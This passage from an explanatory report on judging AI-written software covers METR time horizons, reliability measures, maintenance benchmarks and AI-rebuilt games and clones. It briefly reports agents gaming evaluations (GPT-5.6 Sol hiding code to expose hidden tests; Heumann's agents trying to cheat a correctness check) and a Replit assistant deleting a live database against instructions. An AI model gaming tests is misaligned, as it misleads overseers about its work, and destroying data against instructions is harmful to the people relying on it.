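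Automatic testing can run many more trials on a finished product. The repaired C compiler handled about 200,000 programs generated by the fuzzer Csmith without a detected error. This puts its rate of detectable errors below roughly one in 67,000, but only for programs like those Csmith generates.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons measure how difficult a task an AI can complete at a given level of reliability, with difficulty measured by how long the task takes people. *Measaring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. METR then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve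 that predicts the agent's success from human time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts those success rates. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which agents usually finish several times faster.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. METR's curve can be written as ln(p/(1 − p)) = b × log₂(H/t), where p is the chance of success, t the human time, H the 50% horizon and b the steepness. A steeper curve would bring the two horizons closer together. For GPT-5 at p = 80%, the left side is 1.39 and H/t is about 5.5, which is 2.45 doublings, so b is about 0.57.

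Extending GPT-5's curve gives a horizon of about nine minutes for 90% success and half a minute for 99%. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The half-minute figure is therefore only an illustration, but it shows how much shorter than two hours a task may have to be for GPT-5 to complete it reliably.

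The curve is shallow partly because tasks of the same length differ so much in difficulty. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It reaches 80% success only on shorter tasks, most of which it completes every time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. GPT-5's 80% horizon lies in that range, so a small error in measuring its ability could move the horizon a long way.

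By 2026, METR's tasks were too easy to measure the best models reliably. METR's first time horizons for Claude Opus 4.6, in February, were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that a correction in March reduced the 50% horizon to about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and warns against taking the 12 hours literally. In May, METR added an early measurement of Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

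METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol gave three estimates of the 50% horizon but no 80% horizon. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness, for example by hiding code in a trial submission to reveal a task's hidden tests. METR (2026) normally counts cheating as failure.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval |
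|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement. In November its next capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), again described public models' abilities as getting harder to measure.

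The growth trend in time horizons is more certain than any individual model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, added uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans to METR's analysis. The time it takes horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would more than double or halve the horizons. Predicting that horizons will keep growing is therefore safer than claiming that a particular model has passed 12 hours.

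Horizons on METR's tasks may also be much longer than horizons at work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and the people it times are new to the material, so they take longer than an experienced colleague would. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's measure with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated horizons at 80% success were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This is a stronger objection to the extrapolations than to METR, which warns that horizons on different kinds of work can differ by orders of magnitude.

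### Reliability apart from accuracy

A time horizon combines an agent's ability and its reliability in one number. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They drew on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people to define four dimensions of reliability and 12 ways to measure them.

| Dimension | What it covers | What the clinic would want |
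|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether outcomes, steps and costs stay the same when someone repeats a request | The same page of requirements always produces a working system, at a similar price |
| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds after rewording, tool failures or changes of format | "Call off" on the manager's page works as well as "cancel" |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | The agent warns the manager when its program is likely to be faulty |
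| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm follows | The agent never deletes patient records while installing an update |

Robustness here describes the agent, whereas the robustness of a booking system is about what patients do to it.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times, reworded each request in five ways and made tools fail 20% of the time. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy improved substantially but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible gains on GAIA.

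Recent models are better than older ones at judging whether they will succeed, and they break fewer rules. Most models coped well when tools failed, but many did worse when the researchers reworded a request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

For each task, the consistency score is (2s − 1)², where s is the share of successful runs. An agent that succeeds in five out of five runs scores 1, four out of five gives 0.36, and three out of five gives 0.04. But an agent that fails all five times also scores 1. Rabanser and colleagues designed the score this way to keep it independent of accuracy, and it is useful for finding erratic agents. It can't serve as a criterion for building software, because an agent that never delivered anything would score 1, whereas pass^k would give it zero.

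Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that always succeeded would be perfectly reliable, but argue that reliability still needs a separate measure because real models are far from perfect. Two agents that each succeed with 90% of clinics can differ in how predictably they fail. If one fails only with clinics that take online payments, those clinics can hire a person instead, but if the other fails at random, every clinic has to check its program.

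The study is a reason not to assume that reliability rises as fast as accuracy. It doesn't measure how reliably AI builds software, because neither benchmark requires the AI to produce a program. It also used only one harness per benchmark, did not test Claude Code or Codex, and included no models newer than those of mid-2026.

### When failures are cheap

A builder that fails often can still be useful. If the clinic can recognise a bad program immediately and ask for another at $40, an agent that succeeds half the time costs an average of $80 per working program. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, allowing five attempts per task instead of one raised the share of tasks DeepSWE-preview solved from 34.4% to 52.9%. Rabanser and colleagues say human review has allowed coding assistants to spread widely despite imperfect reliability.

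All of this depends on recognising the incorrect programs. Suppose each program an agent writes is correct with probability p, and the checks accept every correct program but reject only a share d of the incorrect ones. If the agent keeps trying until a program passes, that program is correct with probability p/(p + (1 − p)(1 − d)).

| Programs right at each attempt | Accepted programs that are good, if checks catch half the bad ones | If checks catch 90% |
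|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 71% |
| 50% | 67% | 91% |
| 90% | 95% | 99% |

More attempts do not improve these figures, because when a bad program fails the checks, the next attempt might produce another bad program that passes them. The left-hand column of results is plausible for subtle faults, since the best model's own tests caught only 55.5% of them in TestSuiteBench.

Retrying also doesn't help with tasks that an agent never gets right. Devstral-2 failed all five attempts on about 24% of its tasks. Nor can retrying undo some failures. Building the software again doesn't help a patient who has already taken the morning off for an appointment slot that someone else has. Rabanser and colleagues cite an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

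The objection does show that only versions that reach the customer should count as trials. If a harness builds five versions, tests them and hands over one, that is one trial, just as a contractor isn't judged on discarded drafts. But if the clinic's manager has to open five programs to find the one that works, the builder has failed four times. The clinic's first website failed to load after it had reached the manager, so the second judge was right to count it as a failure.

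## What separates a toy application from a maintained system?

Suppose the agent's booking system works on the day it arrives. Over the next year, the clinic will hire a sixth doctor, its text-message provider will change its service, and someone will discover a security hole in the calendar library. A maintained system has to keep working for other people through changes like these, both to the program and to everything around it, while a toy application only has to work now for the person who made it. Most demonstrations of AI-written software are closer to toy applications, but most people who pay for software need maintained systems.

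### Brooks's four stages

In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) asked why pairs of programmers working in garages hadn't replaced large industrial teams. Newspapers occasionally reported that such a pair had written something better than a large team could, and every programmer believed it, because industrial teams reportedly managed only 1,000 statements a year. Brooks answered that the two groups were making different things.

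The duo makes what Brooks calls a program, which its author can run on the machine where they wrote it. A program becomes a programming product once anybody can run, test, repair and extend it, which requires general inputs, thorough tests and documentation. It becomes part of a programming system once it works with other programs through precisely defined interfaces, stays within fixed limits on memory and computer time, and has passed tests with the other parts in all expected combinations. Brooks estimated that each of these steps at least triples the cost.

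| Stage | The clinic's version | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Takes bookings on one laptop | 1 |
| Programming product | Any clinic can install it, and any competent programmer can repair it | 3 |
| Part of a programming system | Exchanges data with the clinic's payment and patient-record software | 3 |
| Programming systems product | Does both | 9 |

Brooks's threefold costs are a manager's rule of thumb, and he gave no data for them. Ballew (2021), in *The Mythical Man-Month*, quotes a later edition in which Brooks calls the two factors "essentially independent", which is why he multiplied them. Agents can write documentation and extra tests for a few dollars, so turning a program into a product may now cost less than three times as much. The cost of testing combinations of parts probably hasn't fallen as much, because the number of combinations grows rapidly with each added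 part.

Brooks's stages are still a good way to sort AI's work. Claude's C compiler built Linux on the system where agents had developed the compiler, but failed on "hello world" on other people's machines. This is almost exactly the difference Brooks described between a program and a programming product.

### Why software has to keep changing

Meir Lehman of IBM's research division studied what happens to programs after delivery. Under the 1980 wording of his 1974 law of continuing change, a program that people use and that reflects some other reality "undergoes continual change or becomes progressively less useful" (Rickard, *Laws of Software Evolution*). Another of the 1974 laws is that a system's entropy, or disorder, increases with time unless people work to contain it (Herraiz, 2013, *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution*).

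Lehman exempted programs whose whole purpose is to meet an exact specification, such as one that solves a chess puzzle. Such programs hardly need to change. The clinic's system is at the other extreme. It is part of how the clinic works, so it goes out of date when the clinic changes. Much of the best evidence about AI-written software concerns programs near the exempt end, such as an agent's rebuild of gotree, where the reference program does not change.

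The international standards body ISO (2023) divides the quality of software products into nine characteristics in its standard ISO/IEC 25010. One is maintainability, which arc42's *ISO/IEC 25010* gives as how effectively and efficiently the "intended maintainers" can modify a product. An explanatory page on the standard, *Maintainability*, lists five components. Applied to the clinic, they are:

- modularity: a change to reminders leaves bookings alone
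- reusability: the code that checks opening hours also works for the phone line
- analysability: a maintainer can find out why Tuesday's list is empty
- modifiability: a maintainer can add a sixth doctor without introducing faults
- testability: somebody can write tests that show whether the sixth doctor works

These are hard to score from outside, but Brooks, Lehman and the standard suggest some signs that a judge who isn't a programmer could check.

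| Sign of a maintained system | At the clinic | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | Reception and patients rely on it every working day | Usage records, and a list of reported faults |
| Stored data | Two years of appointments survive a redesign of the database | A comparison of records before and after |
| Updates | A new version goes live without losing bookings, and the clinic can return to the old one | Release history |
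| Security fixes | The hole in the calendar library is closed within days | Dates of the warning and the repair |
| Other people's code | Reminders still go out after the text-message company changes its service | Faults that followed outside changes |
| Years of change | The twentieth new feature costs about as much as the second and breaks nothing | Cost and faults per change |

A few months of use can provide evidence for most rows of the table. Evidence for the last row takes years to gather, so researchers have built benchmarks that compress a program's history into a few hours.

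### Agents extending their own code

In most coding benchmarks, an agent makes one change and never has to build on it. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents build on their own code. Each of its 36 problems has three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196. At the first checkpoint, the agent builds a program from a written specification. At each later one, it gets a new specification and its code from the previous checkpoint, but has no memory of writing that code.

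One problem asks for a tool that searches source code. The first version handles only Python. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, later ones add searches by code structure and automatic corrections, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters assumptions about Python throughout the first version will have to rewrite much of it each time languages are added. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent has to make these design decisions itself.

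The hidden tests produce three solve rates. The core rate counts checkpoints at which the program does everything the new specification explicitly mentions or shows. The isolated rate also requires the program to pass the tests for errors and less obvious cases of the new features. The strict rate also requires it to pass every test from earlier checkpoints.

On the November leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, GPT-6 Astra has the highest strict rate, 16.3%, with an isolated rate of 31.6% and a core rate of 69.4%. The three rates are nested, so they show where the model failed across the 196 checkpoints. It failed some core behaviour at 60 checkpoints, and at 74 it got the core right but missed a less obvious case. At another 30, it did everything new correctly but failed an older test. It passed every test at the remaining 32.

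Most of the lost checkpoints are failures to finish the new work, and an agent building a fresh program could fail in the same way. Even the 30 aren't all regressions, because the old test may never have passed. A strict rate of 16% does show that an agent working without any reports of failure rarely has a fully correct program at any given point, but it is poor evidence that agents break their programs five times out of six. Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5, and none of them got through a whole problem without failing a test.

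Progress has also been slow. GPT-5.5, which was already available in May, has a strict rate of 14.8%, three checkpoints below GPT-6 Astra's. By comparison, the best score on ProgramBench rose from 0.5% to 19% in about the same period.

### Measuring decay

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself. They gave each function a mass of M × √L, where M is McCabe's cyclomatic complexity and L is the function's number of lines. Their first measure, erosion, is the share of the program's total mass in functions with M above 10, the limit McCabe suggested.

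The clinic's `book` function has an M of 3 and nine lines, so its mass is 3 × √9 = 9. Twenty such functions have a mass of 180. Suppose that over a year an agent keeps adding special cases to one other function until it has an M of 15 and 144 lines. Its mass is 15 × √144, also 180, so the program's erosion is 50%.

The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match a list of wasteful patterns, such as copying data by converting it to text and back.

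| Code | Strict rate | Core rate | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra-high effort | 16.3% | 69.4% | 56% | 16% |
| GPT-5.5, high effort | 14.8% | 66.8% | 49% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | 14.3% | 74.0% | 70% | 35% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra-high effort | 13.3% | 72.4% | 47% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, high effort | 9.2% | 57.7% | 70% | 43% |
| 473 open-source Python projects | – | – | 34% | 19% |

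Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' attempts in the original study. In one attempt, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's code grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, partly because it handled seven options with seven near-identical pieces of code. Human code also decays, as Lehman's law predicts, but erosion rose in only 53% of the open-source projects, and by much less per change.

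The comparison with people is a little unfair to the agents because a checkpoint adds a whole group of features, while a commit in an open-source project may change only a few lines. One long function also makes up a larger share of a small new program than of a large old one. The gap in average erosion is still wide, although GPT-6 Astra's code is now less verbose than code in the average human project.

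It is less clear that erosion does any harm. Some agents got a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid. GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 49% to 21%, well below the human average, but its strict rate also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. GPT-5.3 Codex also wrote much cleaner code, but its strict rate didn't change. If eroded code were what made later checkpoints hard, cleaner code should have helped. Perhaps eight checkpoints are too few for the benefit to appear, or keeping the code tidy took effort away from making it correct.

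### Bad code or broken features?

Agents might struggle with their own earlier code because it is badly organised or because it is already broken. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations with a benchmark called SWE-Maintain.

The study used 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. For the second and third changes, an agent did the same task twice, once starting from code containing the human developers' earlier changes and once from code containing its own. Any average difference between the two sets of runs must come from the inherited code. Five coding systems, each tested with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of runs.

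| Starting code | Pairs | New task works and earlier tests pass, from developers' code | The same, from the agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Agent's own code already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Agent's own code passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

When agents built on their own work, they did worse than on the developers' code if that work was already failing tests, and about as well if it wasn't. The study also looked for features of the earlier changes that might hinder the next one, such as their size or how many other parts of the program they affected, and found none. Part of the 1.9% comes from the scoring, which counts an inherited failure against the agent until the agent repairs it. But agents' success rate on the new task itself was also 7.6 points lower when they started from their own broken code.

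One agent had to make a library able to read a list of file changes from text. Its code lost the line endings when it split the text into lines, so the hidden tests failed. When the next task called for similar code, the agent copied its earlier method and failed again. It solved that same task when it started from the developers' code instead of its own.

Another case shows the risk of relying on tests alone. An agent had to update a scheduling library for Python 3, which lacks an old command the library used. The developer had defined a replacement once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the places that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. By the third task, newer code in the project relied on the developer's definition, and the agent's version failed eight of ten tests. The example is slightly artificial, because people wrote the newer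 code for the developer's version. But programmers expect old names to work across a whole file, and after the agent's narrow repair they didn't.

Pan and colleagues conclude that agents leave behind more broken behaviour than badly organised code, and that project owners should focus on running all the earlier tests after every change. The agents in the experiment couldn't do this because the tests were hidden. In a project with good tests, an agent would see many of its failures and could repair them at once. The clinic would have only the tests its agent had written, and in TestSuiteBench even the best model's tests missed nearly half the planted faults.

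The experiment was also small. Half the projects had fewer than about 1,750 lines, the typical change was 17 lines, and three changes may be too few for disorder to build up in the code. The two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, were not the strongest available.

### A user who keeps coming back

Neither of those benchmarks includes a user who tries the program and complains. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a simulated user to 61 tasks from 34 existing projects. In one task, a user of the drawing program Excalidraw asks for a menu that creates connected shapes. The user then adds a new requirement, that the connecting lines follow when a shape moves. If a line still stays where it was, the user reports that the program doesn't do what was already requested.

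Twelve models attempted every task in three ways, all using Claude Code as the harness. A task counted as complete if the final program met every requirement and still did everything the project had done before.

| What the user does | Average of 12 models | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Gives all requirements at the start | 40.3% | 59.0% |
| Adds requirements one step at a time | 51.6% | 68.9% |
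| Adds requirements in steps and reports failures | 64.1% | 72.1% |

The agent did worst when it received a complete specification at the start. Smaller requests probably let it concentrate on one thing, and they also gave it more turns to notice mistakes. That is encouraging for the clinic, whose manager could never write everything down in advance.

To get these results, the user made an average of 2.3 new requests and 2.4 failure reports per task, and the reports often didn't help. When a stage failed its checks, the agent got everything right within two further attempts only 15.4% of the time. Of the requirements that had passed once and were checked again later, 11.4% failed. At that rate, a booking system with twenty working features would lose about two over a few rounds of requests. Carlini's agents had the same problem with the C compiler, where fixes kept breaking other features.

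In 75.3% of the unsuccessful runs, the agent had not properly tested what the user would do. For example, it might test an internal function while the live service kept using the old code. An agent would catch many of these faults by opening the program and clicking its buttons, as Shumer described his agent doing.

GPT-6 Astra's 72.1% in Feng and colleagues' test and its 16.3% on SlopCodeBench could both be used as evidence about whether AI-written software survives change. Feng and colleagues score the final program after a user has reported its faults, which is closer to how people use agents. SlopCodeBench scores each step, gives the agent no feedback, and tests cases that the agent has to infer, which is closer to leaving an agent alone with a program.

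### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Tests can't show whether the people responsible for a project would accept code that works. In open-source projects, a programmer proposes a change as a pull request, and a maintainer reviews it and decides whether to merge it into the main version.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three well-known Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without being told who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of those. METR therefore counted a 68% acceptance rate as a perfect score. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI pull requests that had passed SWE-bench's tests.

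Maintainers rejected some of the changes for style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they broke other code or didn't solve the problem, even though the tests had passed. The second kind of failure is much more serious, but a single figure for rejections combines the two. METR's *Research update towards reconciling slowdown with time horizons* (2025), an earlier and smaller study, had also concluded that automatic scoring may overestimate how useful agents are in practice.

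The 2026 study's results are old because its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. METR also points out that the agents had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor would read the maintainer's comments and try again. It says better instructions might fix many of the problems.

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* gives more recent figures, with AI judges in place of maintainers. Its 100 tasks come from 12 open-source projects, and the requests are short and informal, like a message to a colleague. The basic solve rate counts changes that work. The "tasteful" solve rate counts only those that also avoid bloat, follow the project's conventions and compare reasonably with an expert's version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judge the last two criteria, and a change must score more than two out of five, a threshold Snorkel AI set with help from human reviewers.

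| Model | Works | Works and is "tasteful" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53.7% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.6% | 29.5% |

More than a third of Opus 5.5's working changes failed on quality. In July, *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reported a best tasteful rate of 29.1%, ten points below the best rate in November. Part of this apparent progress must come from changes in how Snorkel AI ran or scored the benchmark, because GPT-5.5's rate also rose, from 15.9% in the July post to 29.5% on the November leaderboard.

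### Claude Code as a maintained product

The best argument that AI can maintain software is that it already maintains some products. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, told a conference in June 2026 that the product was "100% written by Claude Code" and that he had not written a line by hand for about eight months. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’*, reports that a team of Claude agents with different roles reviews each proposed change, while other agents regularly tidy the code and scan it for security holes. Claude also reads bug reports and users' comments, and on many mornings Cherny finds finished changes waiting, tested end to end, with screenshots.

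Claude Code shows nearly all the signs that the table lists for the clinic. Many people, including programmers at large companies, depend on it at work. It is updated constantly. On Snorkel AI's SlopCodeBench leaderboard, the runs with Claude Opus 4.6 used version 2.1.32 and those with Opus 5.5 used version 2.1.280. It has to run on computers that Anthropic doesn't control and work with programs that other people wrote. It has been public for less than two years, since February 2025, but has changed more in that time than many programs do in ten years.

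On this view, the benchmarks mostly measure agents without access to the old tests, reviewers and user feedback that human teams also need to maintain a product well. A product can still be well run if its coding agent has a low strict rate on SlopCodeBench, because a team can catch the failures before release or soon after.

At Anthropic, a person still approves each change after the agents have reviewed it. People also decide what the product should become, and they designed the system of agents that review and tidy the code. Cherny described doing this by looking for whatever was slowing the work and automating it. Programmers also wrote some of the product themselves, since Claude Code had been public for months before Cherny stopped coding by hand.

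The evidence comes from Cherny, who runs the product for Anthropic, which sells it. Cherny said the reviewing agents catch "pretty much every bug", and Lichtenberg remarks that the claim depends heavily on "pretty much". Cherny did not say how many faults reached users or how many changes people rejected. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell how much human approval contributes. The agents are nearly maintaining the product by themselves if approvers reject one change in a thousand, but not if they reject one in five.

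Cherny's other example was Bun, a program for running JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to rewrite it from Zig to Rust in six days, and Cherny estimated that a human team would have needed about a year. Lichtenberg cautions that Sumner knows Bun better than anyone else. The same caution applies to Claude Code. Both cases are strong evidence that experts with agents can maintain large, widely used software, but neither involves anyone like the clinic's manager.

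### Does anyone need to be able to read the code?

ISO defines maintainability in terms of the intended maintainers, who don't have to be people. If agents make every change, a 240-line function is a fault only if it causes agents to fail or raises their costs. Pan and colleagues found neither effect in code that passed its tests. When agents succeeded starting from both their own code and the developers', they used only about 3% more tokens on their own. Many programmers would hate to inherit the 3,167-line component in Claude Code's leaked source, but Anthropic has kept updating the product.

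Readable code is still useful. Reading it can reveal faults that tests miss, as it did when METR's maintainers rejected changes that didn't solve the problem. Agents can read code too, but a model reviewing its own work may repeat its own misunderstanding, and a person who approves a change without understanding it adds little to the review. Readable code also helps when agents get stuck. In the study by Feng and colleagues, most stages that failed were still failing after two reports. At that point a real customer would want to call a programmer, who would charge by the hour to understand the code.

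How much this matters depends on who is available to maintain the program. Anthropic has hundreds of engineers and the newest models. The clinic has neither, so its manager has a stronger interest than Anthropic in code that a stranger could take over, even though she will never read it. A judge could test this directly by giving the same request, such as adding a sixth doctor, to an outside programmer and to a different company's agent, then recording what each charged and what each broke. None of the studies above timed people changing AI-written programs.

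The clinic might also replace its program instead of maintaining it. Under Lehman's 1980 law, a program keeps changing until it is cheaper to replace, which for most of the history of software took many years. At $40 a program, replacement could become the cheaper choice every few months. The manager would keep the requirements, the forty test situations and the appointments, and have an agent rewrite everything else.

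This would make badly organised code almost harmless, but each replacement might miss some of the dozens of small, unwritten behaviours that reception staff will have come to rely on. The best model on ProgramBench fully reproduces only about one existing program in five. Each replacement also has to take over the stored appointments without losing any, while patients are still booking.

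## How much outside help can the AI have had before the result stops counting?

Most of the impressive software AI has built involved outside help. Carlini's agents had GCC and existing test suites when they wrote their C compiler, a skilled engineer directed the agent that wrote the short browser, and people at Anthropic approve each change to Claude Code. Some help is unavoidable, because even the clinic's manager has to tell the agent what the booking system should do.

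A sensible rule is to allow the AI whatever help would be available in the situation the claim is about. If the claim is that a clinic without a programmer can get working software, the agent can have an internet connection, a few hundred dollars and a manager who answers questions. But it can't have an expert repair its code, because the clinic doesn't employ one.

| Help | Example | What a success with this help leaves open |
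|---|---|---|
| A person who steers or repairs | Experts who step in on the hardest parts of a game | Whether the AI would have finished without them |
| A ready-made test suite | The compiler tests that Carlini's agents ran | Whether the AI can tell for itself when a program is right |
| A reference program | The finished game that agents are rebuilding | Whether the AI can work out what a new program should do |
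| Remembered source code | A famous parser that the model saw in training | Whether the AI can write programs unlike those it has seen |
| Internet access | The same parser on a public website | Whether the AI wrote the program or copied it |
| A tailored harness | Instructions and checks made for one project | Whether the AI would do as well on the next project |
| A large budget | Hundreds of billions of tokens for one game | Whether other people could afford to repeat it |

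Ready-made tests can help an AI a lot. On FeatureBench, GPT-5.1-Codex's success rate more than tripled when it could see the tests used for grading. A wave of rebuilt games in autumn 2026 showed that a reference program can help even more.

### Games rebuilt from their finished programs

Game companies usually publish only the compiled program, not the source code. Decompiling a game means working backwards from the compiled program to source code that could have produced it. Fans do this to run old games on new machines, modify them or look for glitches. In the strictest version, called matching decompilation, the new source code must compile to exactly the same bytes as the original. Small teams of volunteers used to spend hours on a single function and years on a game.

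AI has made decompilation much faster. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) reports that projects to rebuild GoldenEye 007, Super Smash Bros. Melee and Halo: Combat Evolved all reached major milestones within a few weeks. *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that decomp.dev, the website where volunteers tracked their progress, closed its public index and stopped accepting new projects but still tracks the existing ones. Koebler (2026), whose headline *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* overstates the change, reports that the site announced on 15 October that it was shutting down because AI had broken the community.

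These rebuilt games are weaker evidence of what AI can do alone than the speed of the rebuilding suggests. TechSpot points out that volunteers had already spent five or six years on many of them, and that AI is mostly completing the last part of the work. The pseudonymous administrator of decomp.dev, quoted by Koebler, complained that people were copying volunteers' unfinished projects and having AI complete them. A judge who saw only the finished source code couldn't tell which parts the AI had written.

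In *Decompiling a Nintendo 64 Game in 84 Days* (Lewis, 2026), the programmer Chris Lewis reports that Snowboard Kids took 84 days to decompile, compared with 596 days for its sequel, which he had worked on first. Lewis calls it a gross oversimplification to credit AI with the whole difference. He had nearly two years of practice by then. Snowboard Kids is also smaller, with 2,145 functions against the sequel's 2,995, and more than a hundred pieces of its code came from a Nintendo library, versions of which are available online.

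Experts also stepped in on about 4.8% of the commits that produced matching code. If those commits were of typical size, they covered about 100 functions, and the decompilation would have fallen just short without the experts. Lewis adds that a skilled human team can work at least as fast, citing Pilotwings 64, a roughly comparable game that was decompiled in 74 days.

### Why an original to compare with helps so much

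Maurice Heumann's attempt to rebuild a 2009 shooter went very differently once it had an automatic comparison with the original. *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes how three agents rebuilt functions while a fourth reviewed their work. After a month, they had decompiled about 80% of the game. It started, displayed its menu and loaded maps, and the code was very readable, so Heumann's team believed the work was good.

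The code was badly wrong. The agents had invented logic in some places, removed it in others, and replaced simple memory reads with look-ups that were orders of magnitude slower. The reviewing agent let many changes through because it accepted the other agents' comments justifying them and didn't check the original.

Heumann concluded that the project had never defined "correctness" and needed an automatic check that compared each rebuilt function with the original and reported a pass or a fail. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 and reports that the agents at first tried to cheat the check. By October, 99% of the game's functions were present and 83% matched the original byte for byte. Heumann described the game as fully playable.

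An original program to copy settles what the new program should do. It also lets an agent check its work without a human, so the agent can keep trying after it fails. In decompilation, the comparison covers one function at a time, which shows the agent roughly where a fault is and lets many agents work separately. The original's programmers have also already decided how to divide the program into parts. Agents that decompile a game can study its machine code, which makes the task closer to translating a program than to writing one. Agents in MirrorCode and ProgramBench, by contrast, can only run the original and see what it does.

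The clinic's first booking system has no original to match. Replacing it later would be easier, because an agent could replay two years of requests through the old and new programs and compare the results. But the comparison doesn't help where the new program is supposed to behave differently. Heumann's team had this problem when they asked for bug fixes and support for other operating systems, which made it hard for the reviewing agent to tell an improvement from a mistake. They eventually put those goals aside to concentrate on the original behaviour.

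Even an exact check doesn't guarantee success. Lewis's earlier post, *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation* (February 2026), reported that agents had quickly raised the matched share of the Snowboard Kids sequel from about 25% to 58%. Progress then slowed and stalled at around 75%, "perhaps for good". The agents could still check every attempt, but the remaining functions were too hard for them. The sequel was evidently finished by August, since Lewis could give the total number of days by then.

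### Clones of office and design software

The clones of commercial software that appeared in October could also be compared with their originals, but the comparison was much weaker. The developer Brandon Thomas used Claude Opus 5.5 to write free replacements for seven Adobe applications, and then for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Koebler called the Adobe and Microsoft clones appearing at the time "mostly-functional".

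Thomas judged the Adobe clones more harshly. InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones* (2026) reports that the developer first projected roughly 100% parity with Adobe within a month, then told Hacker News that the project was "not anywhere close to ready". The project's roadmap listed it as 45% ready for real work and estimated that full parity would take another 2,300 to 4,100 agent-hours. Twenty agents working nonstop could finish in five to nine days, but only if the estimate is right and none of them has to wait for a person to check the results.

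The office clones, which are all early versions, have the same gap between features and usefulness. TechSpot's *The developer who cloned Photoshop using AI* (2026) gives the developer's estimates. The Excel clone has 89% of Excel's menu commands and about 98% of its worksheet functions, but is only around 50% ready for real work. The PowerPoint clone has 79% parity across 191 features and is around 55% ready.

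Worksheet functions have the highest figure, and they are also the easiest part to check automatically, because anyone can give both programs the same numbers and compare the answers. Whether a long document with tracked changes looks right, or a drawing tool feels right to use, is much harder to check automatically, so the original is mainly useful there for a person to compare by eye. A judge should therefore ask both whether a project had an original and whether it had an automatic way to compare its results with that original.

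### Looking up the answer

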